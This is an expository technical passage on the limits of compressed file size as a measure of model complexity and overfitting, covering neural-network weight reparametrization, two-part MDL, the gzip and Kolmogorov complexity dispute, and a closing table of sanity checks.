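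Cilibrasi and Vitányi report in *Clustering by Compression* that their results hardly depended on the type of compressor. However, Borbely points out that most early applications of the normalized compression distance used fairly small files. Agreement among compressors on small files is no evidence that they will agree on the weights of a large network.

Compressing a file joined to itself is a quick test of the compressor's memory. If the second copy adds nearly as much to the compressed size as the first, the compressor cannot connect distant parts of the file, and LZMA or another program with a longer memory is a better choice. Passing this test does not guarantee the most accurate results, though. PPMZ recognized copies best of the four but never sorted the malware most accurately.

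### Many files for one function

Reordering a network's hidden units changes the weight file but not the predictions. In many networks, doubling all the weights going into a unit and halving all the weights coming out also changes the file but not the predictions.

Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, gives a small example with two matrices that a network applies one after the other, first A and then B:

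| | A | B | Distinct values | Entropy per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 4), (4, 8) | (½, ¼), (1, ½) | 6 | 2.5 bits |
| Rescaled | (1, 2), (1, 2) | (1, 1), (2, 2) | 2 | 1 bit |

Each pair in brackets is a row. Dividing the rows of A by 2 and 4 and multiplying the columns of B by the same numbers gives the second version. The product BA stays the same, so the network computes the same function, but the second version is easier to compress.

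Koike-Akino searched for such savings in SmolLM2, a family of small language models. The search tries a change to one weight matrix, compresses the whole model with Zstandard (zstd), and keeps the change only if the file shrinks and the model's behaviour stays within a set limit. The table shows how much smaller the compressed file of the 135-million-parameter model became, and how much of the saving remained when the same weights were compressed with other programs, including ZipNN, which is designed for neural networks.

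| Permitted change | Zstandard | gzip | Brotli | ZipNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the tested outputs | 14.4 KB | 6.1 KB | 5.0 KB | 0.3 KB |
| Small changes in the weights | 32.5 KB | 25.0 KB | 36.7 KB | −5.0 KB |
| Small changes in next-word probabilities | 43.4 MB | 44.2 MB | 44.5 MB | 39.4 MB |

The compressed model started at 208.5 MB, so the exact changes saved 0.007%. This suggests that the order and scale of the units explain little of the difference between two raw weight files. If two models of this size differ by 1%, or 2 MB, the cause is probably something else. But the search covered only some of the possible changes and could have missed larger savings.

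Specifying an order for the 512 hidden units in a layer takes log2(512!) = 3,875 bits, or 484 bytes. Reordering them can therefore change the file's K by at most that much, plus a constant, while the layer's weights may take half a megabyte.

The changes that slightly altered the model's behaviour saved 20.8%, and 23.4% in the 360-million-parameter model. They rounded off up to four of the low-order binary digits of each weight and set some small weights to zero. At a setting that saved 20.7%, the smaller model's accuracy on five test tasks changed by at most about half a percentage point. So if one model's raw file is 10% smaller than another's, the difference may come entirely from digits that hardly affect any prediction. Savings of this size appeared with every compressor, whereas savings of a few kilobytes depended on the compressor and sometimes became increases in size.

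Rescaling matters more once the weights have been rounded. If a hidden unit has incoming weights of about 0.03 and outgoing weights of about 3, rounding to multiples of 0.1 would set its incoming weights to zero and remove the unit. The same unit with weights of about 0.3 on both sides would remain. The procedure of DeMoss and colleagues uses one rounding step for all the weights, so an important unit with badly balanced weights could require a finer step for the whole network. Two networks that make identical predictions could therefore have quite different compressed sizes.

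Aaronson gives an example in which coarse-graining removes a pattern completely. He replaces each 0 in a string with 01 and each 1 with 10, so that 00110 becomes 0101101001. Averaging each pair then gives one half everywhere, however regular the original was. DeMoss and colleagues avoid this problem by checking the loss after rounding, since a network that has lost an important pattern would make worse predictions.

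The way a program divides the weights into files also affects the result. In an early version of the search, Koike-Akino compressed each module of the network separately and found a saving of 67,971 bytes. When the same weights were compressed as a single stream, the saving fell to 6,194 bytes. The 14.4 KB in the table came from a new search that compressed the whole model at every step.

A rewritten file can also be much larger than necessary. Koike-Akino created an artificial series of checkpoints, disguised their structure by multiplying the factors by arbitrary matrices that cancel out, and compressed the series to 6,162 bytes. The search removed 3,418 of those bytes (55%). In a real series of five checkpoints, it saved only 97 bytes out of 60.6 MB, so ordinary training does not seem to disguise structure in this way, though software that converts or merges models might.

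A network's compressed size can change with the order of its hidden units or the scale of its weights, even when its predictions stay the same. To check for this, one can make several copies of the network with the hidden units in random order and the weights rescaled by random powers of two, confirm that the predictions haven't changed, and compress each copy. If the copies' compressed sizes differ by as much as those of the two models being compared, the comparison is inconclusive.

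### A shorter description of a worse model

Two-part MDL suggests a simple search that starts with any model and switches whenever another model gives a shorter total description of the data. Adriaans and Vitányi show in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* that a switch can lead to a model that fits worse, even if the search would eventually reach the best one.

Randomness deficiency measures how well a model fits the data. It is the number of bits needed to pick out the data from all the datasets of that size that the model allows, minus the length of the shortest program that prints the data given the model. If the deficiency is close to 0, the data look like an ordinary draw from the model. If it is large, the data have a pattern that the model leaves out.

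One of their examples uses finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that read a string and accept or reject it. Suppose the data are all 256 strings of ten bits that start with 0 and contain an even number of 1s. Adriaans and Vitányi compare the first two automata below for strings of any length. The third is the correct rule, and the numbers apply their code to ten bits:

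| What the automaton accepts | States | Total description (bits) | Randomness deficiency (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 256 strings, stored one by one as a branching tree | 769 | 14,800 | about 0 |
| Any string with an even number of 1s | 2 | 520 | about 500 |
| Strings that start with 0 and have an even number of 1s | 4 | 34 | about 0 |

Switching from the stored list to the two-state automaton shortens the description by about 14,300 bits. But the automaton also accepts 256 strings that start with 1, which the source never produces. It spreads its probability over twice as many strings as it should, so every new string takes one more bit to encode than necessary.

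Adriaans and Vitányi prove that a switch does improve the fit if it saves more bits than the old model's code wasted, plus a small logarithmic margin. The waste is the length of the model's code minus its Kolmogorov complexity. Here the four-state rule describes the same set as the stored list in a few dozen bits, so the list wasted more than 14,700 bits, and the saving of 14,300 was not enough. (Their other worked example, in which a string of n bits consists of three equal parts, cannot be right as printed, because it gives one part of n/3 bits a complexity of 4n/9.)

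A general-purpose compressor wastes some bits, and nobody can calculate how many in general because Kolmogorov complexity (K) is uncomputable. A shorter file can therefore mean only that the compressor handled the new model's format better. Compressing both the old and the new model with several programs and comparing the smallest results removes some of the waste. Held-out error can show whether the remaining difference reflects a better model.

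### The dispute over gzip

Shalizi writes on his page that it is a "very bad" idea to use gzip to estimate Kolmogorov complexity or entropy rates. The generator example clearly supports his objection for Kolmogorov complexity. If a file might come from a short program with pseudo-random output, we can learn almost nothing from its gzip size about how small its K could be. His objection for entropy rates concerns gzip's slow convergence, which a CTW or PPM compressor largely avoids on Markov sources.

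Some uses of gzip are still valid despite this argument. A learner that cannot identify the generator cannot predict its output, so treating that output as coin tosses is correct for predicting the next character. File size still gives a valid upper bound on K and can still be used to bound test error. Comparing two files of the same length and format may also be valid, but the example is a reason to support the comparison with evidence.

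In *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, Zenil (2020) describes lossless compression as a statistical method and argues that some newer approaches have a better basis in algorithmic information theory. The alternative is the block decomposition method (BDM), which uses a table of small Turing machines. In principle, such a table could give the digits of π a low complexity, because a small machine could print them.

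Zenil, Soler-Toscano and colleagues (2012), in *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and an Empirical Validation of the Coding Theorem Method*, compared compression with complexity estimates based on how often small Turing machines produce each output. They ran all two-dimensional Turing machines with four states and two symbols, which took 12 days on a supercomputer. About 0.5 trillion of the 3.6 trillion runs halted, producing about a million different patterns. They also used a table of output frequencies to sort short strings into groups of equal estimated complexity, joined the strings in each group into one file without repeating any, and compressed the files. The files of strings rated more complex compressed less.

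The table and the compressor agree where both apply, which supports using either one there. This agreement is not evidence that the table finds patterns in larger objects that a compressor misses. The results also depend on which machines one runs. For example, these machines never produced a 4 × 4 checkerboard, although it is one of the most regular patterns of its size.

The tables would not have exposed Shalizi's generator either. Each small block of its output looks like coin tosses, so BDM would give the whole output almost the same score as real coin tosses.

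Vitányi objects to the theory behind the tables because Levin's theorem connects frequency and complexity only up to a constant. Vitányi expects that constant to be much larger than 100 bits, while the tables give values below about 20 bits. The theorem also allows the error to differ between strings, so it does not guarantee that the tables even rank short strings correctly. Zenil presents his review as a rebuttal to Vitányi's. Zenil's experiments can show that the tables are useful, but they do not resolve the objection about the constant.

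Vitányi defends compressors by assuming that natural data contain no hidden constructions like the digits of π. Dingle and colleagues suggest a way to decide between this defence and Shalizi's objection. An ordinary compressor should give a reasonable estimate if the system that produced the data has little computing power, like a machine with a fixed, finite memory, but not if the system can do more complicated computations or is likely to produce pseudo-random patterns.

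Their own results give Vitányi some support. They wrote each shape that random RNA molecules fold into as a short string, then predicted how often it would occur from the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, assuming that simpler shapes are more common. For molecules of 100 letters, the predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual frequencies of the 17 shapes, on a logarithmic scale. For molecules of 60 letters, which gave seven shapes, the correlation was 0.97. The predicted frequencies were mostly too low, so the compressor was much more reliable for ranking the shapes than for estimating how often each one occurs.

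### Trained models as a test of the defence

Ratsaby's Markov learners pass the test that Dingle and colleagues propose. Both the source and the learner have a short, fixed memory, and the correct rule is a repeating pattern that gzip can easily detect.

Compressed size can greatly overestimate the complexity of raw neural network weights. Like the output of Shalizi's program, a network's initial weights come from a pseudo-random generator and a seed. An untrained network can therefore have a weight file of many megabytes that gzip hardly shrinks, although a short program and the seed reproduce it exactly.

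If the arithmetic is reproducible, the training program, the data and the seed together determine a network's final weights, so the Kolmogorov complexity K of the weight file is at most their combined length. This limit is not very informative for CIFAR-10, because the training images alone take about 150 MB. But for the modular-arithmetic networks of DeMoss and colleagues, a simple rule and a seed generate the training data. A self-contained program that trains the network and prints its 900 KB of weights would probably take only a few kilobytes.

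The network that has memorized its data and the one that has learned the rule are two stages of the same training run. The programs that print their weights differ only in the number of training steps, which takes perhaps 20 bits to state. Both weight files therefore have a K below the same low limit, and an exact measurement of K might not distinguish them. The compressed size after coarse-graining did distinguish them. It reflects how precisely the weights must be stored to preserve the network's loss, which is more useful here than K. Compressed size can thus be a good indicator of overfitting even if Shalizi is right that it is a bad estimate of Kolmogorov complexity.

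The outputs of these networks also test Vitányi's assumption, because we can work out how well gzip compresses them. Suppose a network has learned addition modulo 113 perfectly, and we write its answers to all 12,769 pairs to a file, row by row, with one byte per answer. Each row is the previous row shifted by one place, so gzip needs little more than one copy instruction per row and shrinks the file to roughly 500 bytes.

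For multiplication, the program that prints the table differs from the one for addition by a single character, but gzip cannot use the pattern. In the row for the number a, each answer is the previous one plus a, so two neighbouring answers determine their place in the table. Outside the row of zeros, no such pair occurs twice. PPM also fails, because no context of two answers recurs. The gzip file takes about 11,000 bytes, the same as for random answers.

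A network that has learned multiplication perfectly would therefore look as complex as one that guesses or one that has only memorized its training pairs. For addition, the same measurement would easily distinguish them. Storing each answer as its difference from the previous one, modulo 113, would fix the problem for multiplication, because the row for a would then consist almost entirely of the number a, and gzip would reduce the table to a few hundred bytes. But choosing that format requires knowing the pattern. On a real task, where nobody knows the pattern, a file that does not compress could mean either that the model has memorized its data or that it has learned something the compressor cannot detect.

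### A set of checks

One can test whether a measure detects overfitting by applying it to a model known to overfit. Training the same design on shuffled labels, as Sakabe and colleagues did, produces such a model. If the measure does not rate this model as more complex than one trained on the real labels to the same training accuracy, it is not a reliable way to detect overfitting in other models. The output files for multiplication would fail this test, since the files from both models would take about 11,000 bytes.

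A more direct test is to check whether compressed size ranks a few models with known held-out error by their generalization gap. If it does not, there is no reason to trust it on models without held-out data.

| Check | What to do | Sign of trouble | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | Compress random files of the same length and format | A model that predicts well has a file as large as a random one | The output of a pseudo-random generator, which looks random to every compressor |
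| Doubled file | Compress the file joined to a copy of itself | The second copy adds nearly as much as the first | Patterns other than exact repeats |
| Several compressors | Use at least one with a long memory, such as LZMA, and one that predicts from context, such as PPM | The compressors rank the models differently | Patterns that none of them can use, such as the multiplication table |
| Several serializations | Reorder and rescale the hidden units, use one file or many, and store values or differences | The size of one model varies as much as the sizes of different models | Equivalent versions that nobody tried |
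| Shuffled labels | Train the same design on shuffled labels to the same training accuracy | The resulting file is no larger than with the real labels | Whether the measure also detects mild overfitting |
| Held-out error | Compare compressed size with the generalization gap for a few models | The two rank the models differently | Whether the result carries over to other designs and datasets |
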